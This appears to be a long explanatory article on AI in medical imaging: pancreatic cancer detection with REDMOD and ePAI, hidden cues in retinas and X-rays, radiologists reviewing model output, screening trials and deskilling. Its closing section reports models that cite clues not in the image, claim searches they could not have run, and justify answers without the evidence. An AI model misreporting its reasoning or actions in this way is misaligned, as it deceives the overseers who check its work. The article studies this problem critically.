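Hindsight makes it harder to tell which findings experts can see in a scan. A reviewer who knows that the patient developed cancer may count a harmless irregularity as a sign. *Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews of scans taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. The share with visible signs, such as a widened pancreatic duct, ranged from 16% to 71%. A fairer test would put marks on healthy people's scans too, and check whether radiologists accept the marks on the cancer scans more often.

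### How REDMOD reads a normal-looking pancreas

In April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues described a model called REDMOD in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection*. They collected 219 prediagnostic scans that radiologists had originally reported as clear, and 1,243 scans of people who did not develop the cancer during three years of follow-up. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* gives the main steps:

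1. Software finds the pancreas and traces its outline.
2. It calculates 968 numbers that describe the tissue, including its texture. Pixel values of 50, 50, 50, 50 and of 40, 60, 40, 60 have the same average brightness, but the second patch is rougher.
3. A selection procedure keeps 40 of these features that predict cancer without duplicating one another. Of the 40, 90% come from wavelet-filtered copies of the scan, which separate fine detail from coarse. With unfiltered features the AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82.
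4. Two types of statistical model, logistic regression and gradient boosting, combine the features into a risk score.

The model scores the pancreas as a whole. Hall (2026) explains in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that the training scans had no distinct tumour to outline, so the model could not learn to locate one.

Because there were 968 features and only 156 cancer cases to train on, some features will seem to predict cancer by luck. The separate test set of 63 cancer cases and 430 controls is therefore essential. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 cases, a sensitivity of 73.0%, and its specificity was 81.1%. The median lead over diagnosis was 475 days. *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology* reports that an earlier model by Mukherjee and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98 on prediagnostic scans. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82, but the test sets differed,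 so the lower figure doesn't show that REDMOD is worse. The gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

The model might also have used age as a shortcut. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, gives the average age as 69 for the cancer patients and 64 for the controls, even though the researchers matched the groups by age. The pancreas changes as people get older, so a model could perform better by detecting age. If ages in each group had a standard deviation of 11 years, a program that used only the patient's age would have an AUC of about 0.63. Age could explain some of REDMOD's performance but not most of it. REDMOD's specificity held up on two outside sets of scans, at 81.3% and 87.5%. The coverage doesn't report sensitivity for either set, so the 73.0% sensitivity is based on 63 patients.

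### The comparison with two radiologists

Two radiologists read the same scans without knowing the outcomes, and their combined sensitivity was 38.9%, which matches 49 correct flags in 126 readings. BMJ Group calls them experienced, and Hall reports that they had three years of experience after residency. Two people are too few to represent abdominal radiologists in general.

The radiologists also used a stricter cut-off than REDMOD. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their average specificity as 92.2%, so they flagged 7.8% of the healthy people while REDMOD flagged 18.9%. If their suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, a common assumption in statistics, they would have found about 60% of the cancers had they flagged as many healthy people as REDMOD did. That would cut REDMOD's lead from 34 percentage points to about 13. The 95% interval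 for REDMOD's sensitivity runs from 60.0% to 78.7%, so it was probably still better than these two radiologists. But "nearly twice the sensitivity" overstates the difference.

The radiologists flagged the cancer patients five times as often as the healthy people. If the cancers had left no visible trace, the two rates would have been about the same. The radiologists may have noticed subtle changes that fell short of a mass. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception", but that can't be true of every scan.

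The evidence for a signal that radiologists cannot see is stronger in scans taken more than two years before diagnosis. REDMOD found 68% of the cancers in these scans, and the radiologists found 23%. The test set included only about 16 of these scans, if their share was the same as in the whole study.

### What an alarm means for a patient

Suppose doctors scan 10,000 people, of whom 1% will develop the cancer. If the test results hold for this group, the outcome would be:

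| | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDMOD | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% |
| Radiologists | 39 | 772 | 4.8% |

REDMOD finds 34 more cancers but raises about 1,100 more false alarms, or 32 for each extra cancer. Even so, a flag raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to about 4%, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.3%. Goenka proposes using it first on people already at higher risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes and a high score on a clinical risk scale. In a group where 4% will develop the cancer, about 14% of the flags would be correct.

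Mammography also produces many false alarms, but doctors have agreed on how to resolve them with more imaging. Goenka says nobody has yet defined an equivalent for REDMOD. Options for following up a positive result include closer surveillance, molecular imaging and a biopsy guided by an ultrasound probe passed down the throat. A doctor who biopsies a pancreas with no visible mass has to guess where to put the needle, so a negative result would not rule out cancer.

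A second CT scan may not help much either. When patients had another scan months later, REDMOD gave the same result 90–92% of the time, which BMJ Group presents as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease. But a healthy pancreas with an unusual texture would probably look unusual on both scans, so REDMOD could repeat a false alarm just as consistently.

### Whether a marked location helps

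Two other models, PANDA and ePAI, mark the location of suspected tumours. PANDA analyses CT scans taken without contrast agent. Radiologists had long considered it impossible to identify pancreatic cancer on such scans. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* describes how annotators outlined each tumour on a contrast-enhanced scan of the same patient, where it was easier to see, and software transferred the outline to the scan without contrast. PANDA could therefore learn from outlines that annotators might not have been able to draw using the scans without contrast alone.

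A doctor who can't see a tumour where PANDA has marked one can check by ordering a contrast-enhanced scan or an MRI of that spot. When the developers ran PANDA on the scans of 16,420 past patients, it raised false alarms for 76, and radiologists could easily rule out 70 of those. It also found 26 lesions that the original doctors had missed. By the time of the study, doctors had already detected eight of them during later care. The researchers invited the other 18 patients for an MRI, but this was during the COVID-19 pandemic and only one came. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm tumour from that patient. The other 17 lesions were not confirmed, and Khan and colleagues stress that the study was retrospective.

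PANDA mostly detects tumours that already exist. ePAI, which Li and colleagues introduced in January 2026, was tested on a harder task, finding cancer in scans taken before diagnosis. It outlines the pancreas, marks every possible lesion and then classifies each one. In scans from 159 patients where radiologists had not reported the cancer at the time, ePAI detected it in 75 patients, with a median lead time of 347 days.

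The paper's abstract describes all 75 cancers as "detected and localized", but in the detailed results, ePAI marked the correct part of the pancreas (head, body or tail) in 75% of them, or about 56 patients. This is a lenient test. In the REDMOD study, 64% of the tumours were in the head, so if the same share applied here, a program that always chose the head would have been right about 64% of the time. Taking a tissue sample also requires a much more precise location than the head, body or tail.

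It isn't clear whether ePAI found cancers that had been overlooked or cancers that can't be seen in the scans. Li and colleagues describe the tumours as visible in retrospect, but they also had a radiologist recheck each prediagnostic scan to confirm that it showed no distinct lesion. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same scan.

In ePAI's reader study, thirty readers, half of them trainees, looked at 175 scans, including 13 prediagnostic ones. ePAI detected four of the 13 cancers (31%), while the readers detected 5.4% on average. Seeing ePAI's marks raised the readers' average by 6.9 points, to about 12%. If the marks had made the four cancers obvious, the readers would have averaged at least 31%. They must often have rejected a correct mark, either because they couldn't see anything there, didn't trust the model or thought the mark showed something harmless.

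The study may also underestimate what radiologists can see. The readers found only 34.2% of the 63 small cancers on diagnostic scans, although radiologists had reported these cancers in ordinary care. The readers watched the scans as videos and knew only the patient's age and sex. ePAI's 31% result is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 prediagnostic scans, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 58%.

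Marking a location does not by itself make alarms more reliable. ePAI's specificity on outside scans was 88.0%. Among 10,000 people, 1% of whom will develop the cancer, ePAI would flag about 47 correctly and 1,188 wrongly, so about 4% of its alarms would be right, the same as for REDMOD. Li and colleagues report that 51–90% of alarms would be right in high-risk groups, but they assume a sensitivity above 94%, which ePAI reached only on scans from the time of diagnosis. A mark does sometimes let a radiologist dismiss a false alarm quickly, as with PANDA.

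### Sex from retinas and race from X-rays

A prediction can be easy to verify even if nobody can see what it is based on. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), by Poplin and colleagues, trained networks on data from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference between men's and women's eyes, but the researchers could check every prediction against the patient's record.

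In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later reported an AUC of 0.93 for a model that clinicians built without writing code. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from another clinic. On those photographs, it did worse on eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision, which suggests that part of the cue is in the fovea. Poplin and colleagues' maps had highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels.

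Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found something similar in chest X-rays. Their networks predicted the race that patients had reported for themselves with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, including at hospitals that had not supplied training images. Radiologists generally regard this as impossible. The team tried to find the cue by testing possible explanations one at a time:

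| Possible cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Several traits together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Regions highlighted by saliency maps | Cover those regions | 0.67 or more |

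The first three cues were too weak on their own, and removing the last two did not eliminate the signal. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was almost as useful as all of it. Networks still performed well after a filter removed so much structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

Later studies suggest that part of the cue comes from how technicians take the X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that a network can identify race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their locations. It also cites the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of images differ, attributes most of the signal to non-biological factors. Gichoya and colleagues found that the signal persisted within a single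 hospital and on a single type of machine. This makes equipment differences a less likely explanation, but technicians could still position patients differently.

Experts can struggle to explain even a cue they can see. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used generated X-rays that differed in one attribute at a time, and found that higher collarbones made a network less likely to classify the patient as Black. A panel of experts suggested that this was due to the direction of the X-ray beam, but that explanation predicts the opposite effect.

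Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports that models seem to use race, sex and age as shortcuts when making diagnoses. A network's ability to detect race doesn't alone prove that a diagnostic model uses it.

### Teaching people what a model found

If researchers can identify a model's cue, they can try to teach it to people. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did this with sex differences in the retina.

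1. They trained a network on part of a set of 4,746 photographs. Its AUC was 0.66 on one group of test images and 0.73 on another.
2. They studied maps of where the network looked, along with images altered to seem more male or more female to it. From these they wrote 14 specific hypotheses, such as "male eyes have more branches in their blood vessels".
3. They measured the 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes.
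4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five still differed. The blood vessels in male eyes had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quadrant. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The last step mattered because the first measurements overestimated the differences. The number of branching points differed between male and female eyes by 0.98 standard deviations in the 100 photographs but by only 0.30 in the 400. Someone who counted them perfectly would pick the male eye from a male–female pair about 76% of the time if the first figure were right, and about 58% if the second were.

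The team then tested 26 ophthalmologists on such pairs. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance, and 65.9% of the time after about 15 minutes of training. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with older research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which beginners matched professionals after being told what to look for.

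The training included 50 practice pairs, with the right answer shown after each. No group practised without also learning about the five features, so the study can't show how much people learned from the explanation and how much from practice.

The share of pairs a person gets right is equivalent to an AUC, so the trained ophthalmologists had an AUC of about 0.66. That is similar to the AUC of the small network they learned from but far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' larger model. Most of what the larger model detects is still unexplained.

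Researchers could try the same approach with REDMOD by showing radiologists maps of its most useful texture features and then testing them on new scans. If the radiologists improved, they could check by eye some of the scans REDMOD flags. Many of the features may be too subtle or too spread out for radiologists to learn to see.

### Waiting for the outcome

A medical record can confirm a patient's sex on the day of the scan, but most of REDMOD's predictions take longer to confirm. A hospital that used REDMOD throughout 2027 and followed every patient for three years would not have complete results until the end of 2030. By then the hospital might have new scanners or a new version of the model, and the results would be for the old ones. If 1% of the patients developed the cancer, the hospital would also need to scan about 6,300 people to match the 63 cases in the original test.

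Even three years of follow-up may be too short. Goenka told Live Science that pancreatic cancer starts developing 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so some people whose alarms count as false after three years could have a cancer that is found later. But the disease is too rare for this to explain most of the false alarms.

Verification bias could also skew the results if doctors scan flagged patients more often than others. A trial called AI-PACED will test REDMOD on people with newly diagnosed diabetes and a high risk score. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, the trial combines repeated CT scans with stored biological samples and will measure detection, false alarms and patient outcomes.

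A successful trial would show how often REDMOD is right about patients like those in the trial, but not whether it is right to flag a particular patient. In the example above, REDMOD flagged 1,944 people, of whom 73 would develop cancer, and doctors would have to decide whether to order more scans or an invasive test before anyone knew which 73.

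## What happens when experts review a more accurate model

According to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the AI tools that US regulators approve for medical decisions usually advise a doctor, who makes the final decision. The doctor may catch the tool's mistakes but may also overrule its correct answers. If the tool is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor's review can therefore make the final decisions worse.

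### When overriding the model helps

Suppose a model is right on 92% of yes-or-no cases and an expert on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 782 | 138 |
| Model wrong | 68 | 12 |

The expert and the model disagree on 206 cases (20.6%), and the model is right in 67% of those. An expert who always accepts the model's answer scores 92%. An expert who overrides half of the disagreements at random corrects 34 mistakes but changes 69 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%, midway between the model's accuracy and the expert's own. To improve on the model, the expert must be more than twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

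An expert who always knew which of them was right would score 98.8%. Review could therefore help a great deal here, but less so as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Cases where they disagree | Model right in those | Accuracy if the expert overrides half at random | Accuracy if the expert always knows who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29.0% | 41% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| 92% | 20.6% | 67% | 88.5% | 98.8% |
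| 98% | 16.4% | 90% | 91.5% | 99.7% |

With the 98% model, the expert has to find the 10% of disagreements where the model is wrong. Overriding now improves accuracy only if the expert is almost nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The model's error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but disagreements are only a fifth less common because most of them come from the expert's own mistakes, so the expert may not notice how much has changed.

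### Radiologists with a better model's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists use such a model by having 227 of them read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The model, CheXpert, estimates the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the model's predictions, some with the patient's history and some with both. Beforehand, the researchers told them how accurate the model was and showed them 50 examples of its output.

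CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's. By contrast, seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

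The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when the model was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors:

- The radiologists gave the model's evidence too little weight compared with their own.
- They treated the model's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

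The second error amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the chance of disease is 50% before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the model each then estimate it at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If their estimates rested on independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both rest on the same hazy patch, the chance is still 75%. The first error alone would reduce how much a radiologist gains from the model but would never make their decisions worse on average, whereas the second can.

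Given these errors, the researchers calculate that most patients should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be worth having them use the model's prediction in many more cases.

The answer key was itself the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The results held up with several other versions of the key, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

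Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied how the effect of the model's help varied among 140 radiologists in the experiment. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale to lowering it by 5.6 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

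Radiologists' skill didn't predict how much they benefited from AI assistance either. At first, the weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most, but low scores are partly bad luck. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit on another, the pattern disappeared.

The accuracy of the prediction mattered more. When the model was within 20 points of the right probability, its prediction reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Mistakes this large were rare (371 readings), but the radiologists often failed to recognise them.

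### Following wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this failure directly, as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

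| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70% on those 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they rejected a fifth of the correct ones and still misread most of the mammograms where the suggestion was wrong.

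These figures may not apply to real tools. A tool that is wrong less than 30% of the time will mislead readers less often, but they may trust it more.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which experience gave better protection against the AI's mistakes. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 readings of these scans, too few to establish whether such mistakes affect experts.

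The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, while many in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment trusted it too much. Both errors stem from difficulty telling when the AI was right. A radiologist who moves partway towards every AI prediction gains too little from the good ones and still loses accuracy on the bad ones. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), five radiology societies warn that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

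One possible remedy is to tell the reader when the AI is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes a test of such a system on mammograms. Readers had a mean sensitivity of 95% with it, 73.3% with a standard AI tool and 61.7% with no AI. Hall doesn't give the specificities, so the sensitivity may have risen only because readers flagged more women.

The test also had far more cancers than ordinary screening. When readers used the standard tool, only 71.1% of the women they cleared were free of cancer, compared with more than 99% in ordinary screening.

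### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

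The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from the same experiment show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

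On the hotel reviews, participants would have scored 64% by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI. They did better than that, so they had some ability to recognise the AI's mistakes, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find papers and extract the results, and checked only small samples by hand. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Almost all the studies were new, so the earlier result was not limited to older AI systems.

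Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis could count toward the second figure, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone. A hospital that reads that doctors improved with AI should therefore ask how well the AI did without them. Results also varied widely between experiments. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

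Radiologists don't always perform better with AI assistance than without it. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

### Why different mistakes matter more than equal skill

A reviewer can correct a model only on cases that the reviewer gets right and the model gets wrong. Take a model that makes eight mistakes in 100 cases, and two possible reviewers:

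| | Accuracy | Model's mistakes the reviewer gets right | Model's right answers the reviewer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Reviewer B | 75% | 6 | 23 |

Reviewer A is nearly as accurate as the model but can raise the model's score only from 92% to 93%. Reviewer B could raise it to 98%, despite being much less accurate. But B is right in only six of the 29 cases where the two disagree, so reaching 98% requires a way to identify those six.

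Averaging ratings avoids leaving this choice to the reviewer. In 2018, researchers compared four algorithms with forensic face examiners, who judge whether two photographs show the same person. The newest algorithm was more accurate than the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings, probably because, as with panels of humans, two people with similar training share more of their mistakes than a person and an algorithm do.

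The examiners judged the faces independently rather than reviewing the algorithm's answers. Their ratings were then averaged with the algorithm's, so the more confident rating decided the answer when the two disagreed. For example, if an examiner leans slightly towards "same person" (+1) and the algorithm's rating is strongly "different people" (−3), the average is −1, or "different people". This works only if both sides' ratings are good guides to whether they are right.

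Radiology has an example of complementary mistakes too. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels in the head, which radiologists read in the course of their normal work without seeing the AI's results. The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% for aneurysms and the radiologists 71.8%, but 92.7% of the radiologists' positive calls were right, compared with 78.2% of the AI's. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

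| Who flagged the scan | Real aneurysms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 55 | 46 |
| Only the radiologist | 30 | 11 |

The AI found more aneurysms than the radiologists but missed 30 that they caught. Checking every scan that either of them flagged would have found all 195. The sensitivities apparently count only aneurysms that at least one of them found, so both figures are probably too high. The study doesn't show what the radiologists would have done with the AI's 101 additional flags, nearly half of which were false.

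### Four ways to divide the work

Whether the human or the AI reviews a case first, and which cases each reviews, can matter as much as their accuracy.

| Workflow | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human first | The radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's, and someone resolves disagreements | It saves no reading time |
| AI first | The radiologist sees the AI's answer while reading the scan | Wrong suggestions influence the reader |
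| AI as triage | The AI's score determines how many radiologists read the scan | Readers may be less careful with scans that have low scores |
| AI alone for low-risk cases | Radiologists read only the scans that the AI scores as suspicious | Nobody checks the cancers that the AI scores as low-risk |

The aneurysm study shows how much a human-first workflow could gain if disagreements are resolved well. In a variant of this workflow, AI rechecks only the scans that people have already cleared. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a French study of this approach, in which the AI rechecked mammograms that the screening programme had classified as normal or benign. The AI could therefore catch missed cancers but could not lead anyone to reverse a correct positive call.

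When the AI is more accurate than the expert, the evidence for having the AI read first and the expert review its answer is mixed at best. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did not improve on average with the AI's predictions.

The strongest evidence is for triage and comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results include interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

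| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI workflow reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

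ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction caused by AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did establish non-inferiority, because the upper limit was below its 20% margin.

Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers. The published rates imply that it found about 338 with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

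MASAI is good evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat a pair of radiologists while doing less work. It doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because the trial had no AI-only group.

The evidence for leaving low-risk cases to AI is weaker because it comes from past scans. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which the AI had an AUC of 0.93. Sending radiologists only the scans that the AI scored as high-risk could have cut their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme that finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that would be one or two missed cancers for every 10,000 women screened. This figure doesn't account for any cancers that the AI might have flagged but the radiologists missed.

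Past scans can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only scans the AI had flagged as suspicious. They might become more alert, or recall more healthy women.

### Loss of skill

Working with AI may also change how well doctors perform without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI. According to HMP Global Learning Network, this rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

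The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection fell in several centres and among most of them. But the study was retrospective and observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed along with the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Differences in patients' age and sex probably don't explain it, because the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

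A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
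|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, especially because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. But the trial is evidence against a lasting effect as large as the one in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after doctors had used AI. In Norway, the largest fall in the odds within the confidence limits was 24% for experienced doctors and 21% for inexperienced ones.

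Both studies could still be right. They counted different kinds of growth, and the Polish doctors were using AI for their other patients at the time, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on, a habit that might carry over to examinations without it.

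If doctors lost skill, they would become worse at overseeing the AI as well as at working without it. In the example at the start of this section, the expert had to be about twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the expert's own accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, the expert would have to be almost three times as likely. Hospitals could watch for such a decline by having doctors read a random sample of cases without AI and comparing their accuracy from year to year.

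## Checking answers that the overseer cannot reproduce

An expert who reviews a more accurate model can improve on its answers only by recognising which are wrong. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide, since several models in RadLE 2.0 gave wrong answers with high stated confidence. An overseer can also read the model's reasons, look for contradictions or get help from other models. Researchers can measure how well each method works on tasks with known answers, then consider whether it would work on tasks where the answers are unknown.

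### Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's

Talreja and colleagues graded models' explanations by comparing them with 800 reasoning chains that their three GeoGuessr experts wrote. An AI judge rated each point in a model's chain from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the expert's chain. Precision is the average of these ratings. Recall is the average when the judge instead rates each of the expert's points against the model's chain, and F1 combines precision and recall.

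| Who wrote the chain | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (open-weight) | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 |
| A model that knew the location but had no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro came within three points of the experts on precision but trailed them by 27 on recall. It lost marks mainly for leaving out clues, so a model that writes less may get a lower score even if its reasoning is just as good.

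GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 of the nine models, but it named the right country only 77.8% of the time, compared with about 90% for the two Gemini Pro models. An overseer who chose the model with the best explanations would have picked one that got the country wrong more than twice as often as either Gemini Pro model.

Talreja and colleagues sort the errors in the models' chains into four types:

- Misattribution: the model links a clue to one country when several share it, as with the "German" roadside post in Czechia.
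- Hallucination: the model cites something that isn't in the picture, such as a road sign in a particular language.
- False tool use: the model reports a search that it could not have run.
- Irrelevance: the model states something true of almost anywhere, such as "the sky is blue with white clouds".

Misattribution is the hardest of the four for a non-expert to catch. Clues that a model missed are even harder to catch, because nothing in the chain points to them. In one scene, an expert noticed distant snow poles and faint long dashes at the edge of the road, which ruled out Sweden and suggested Norway. The models tended to overlook details this small.

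The models often justify a guess they have already made, so a chain of reasoning can sound convincing even if the clues in it did not affect the guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when the researchers removed the images and videos, but the model still gave reasons for its answers. When asked whether a musician could touch the director without standing up, it correctly said no and explained that the director was too far away, even though it had no image or video from which to judge the distance.

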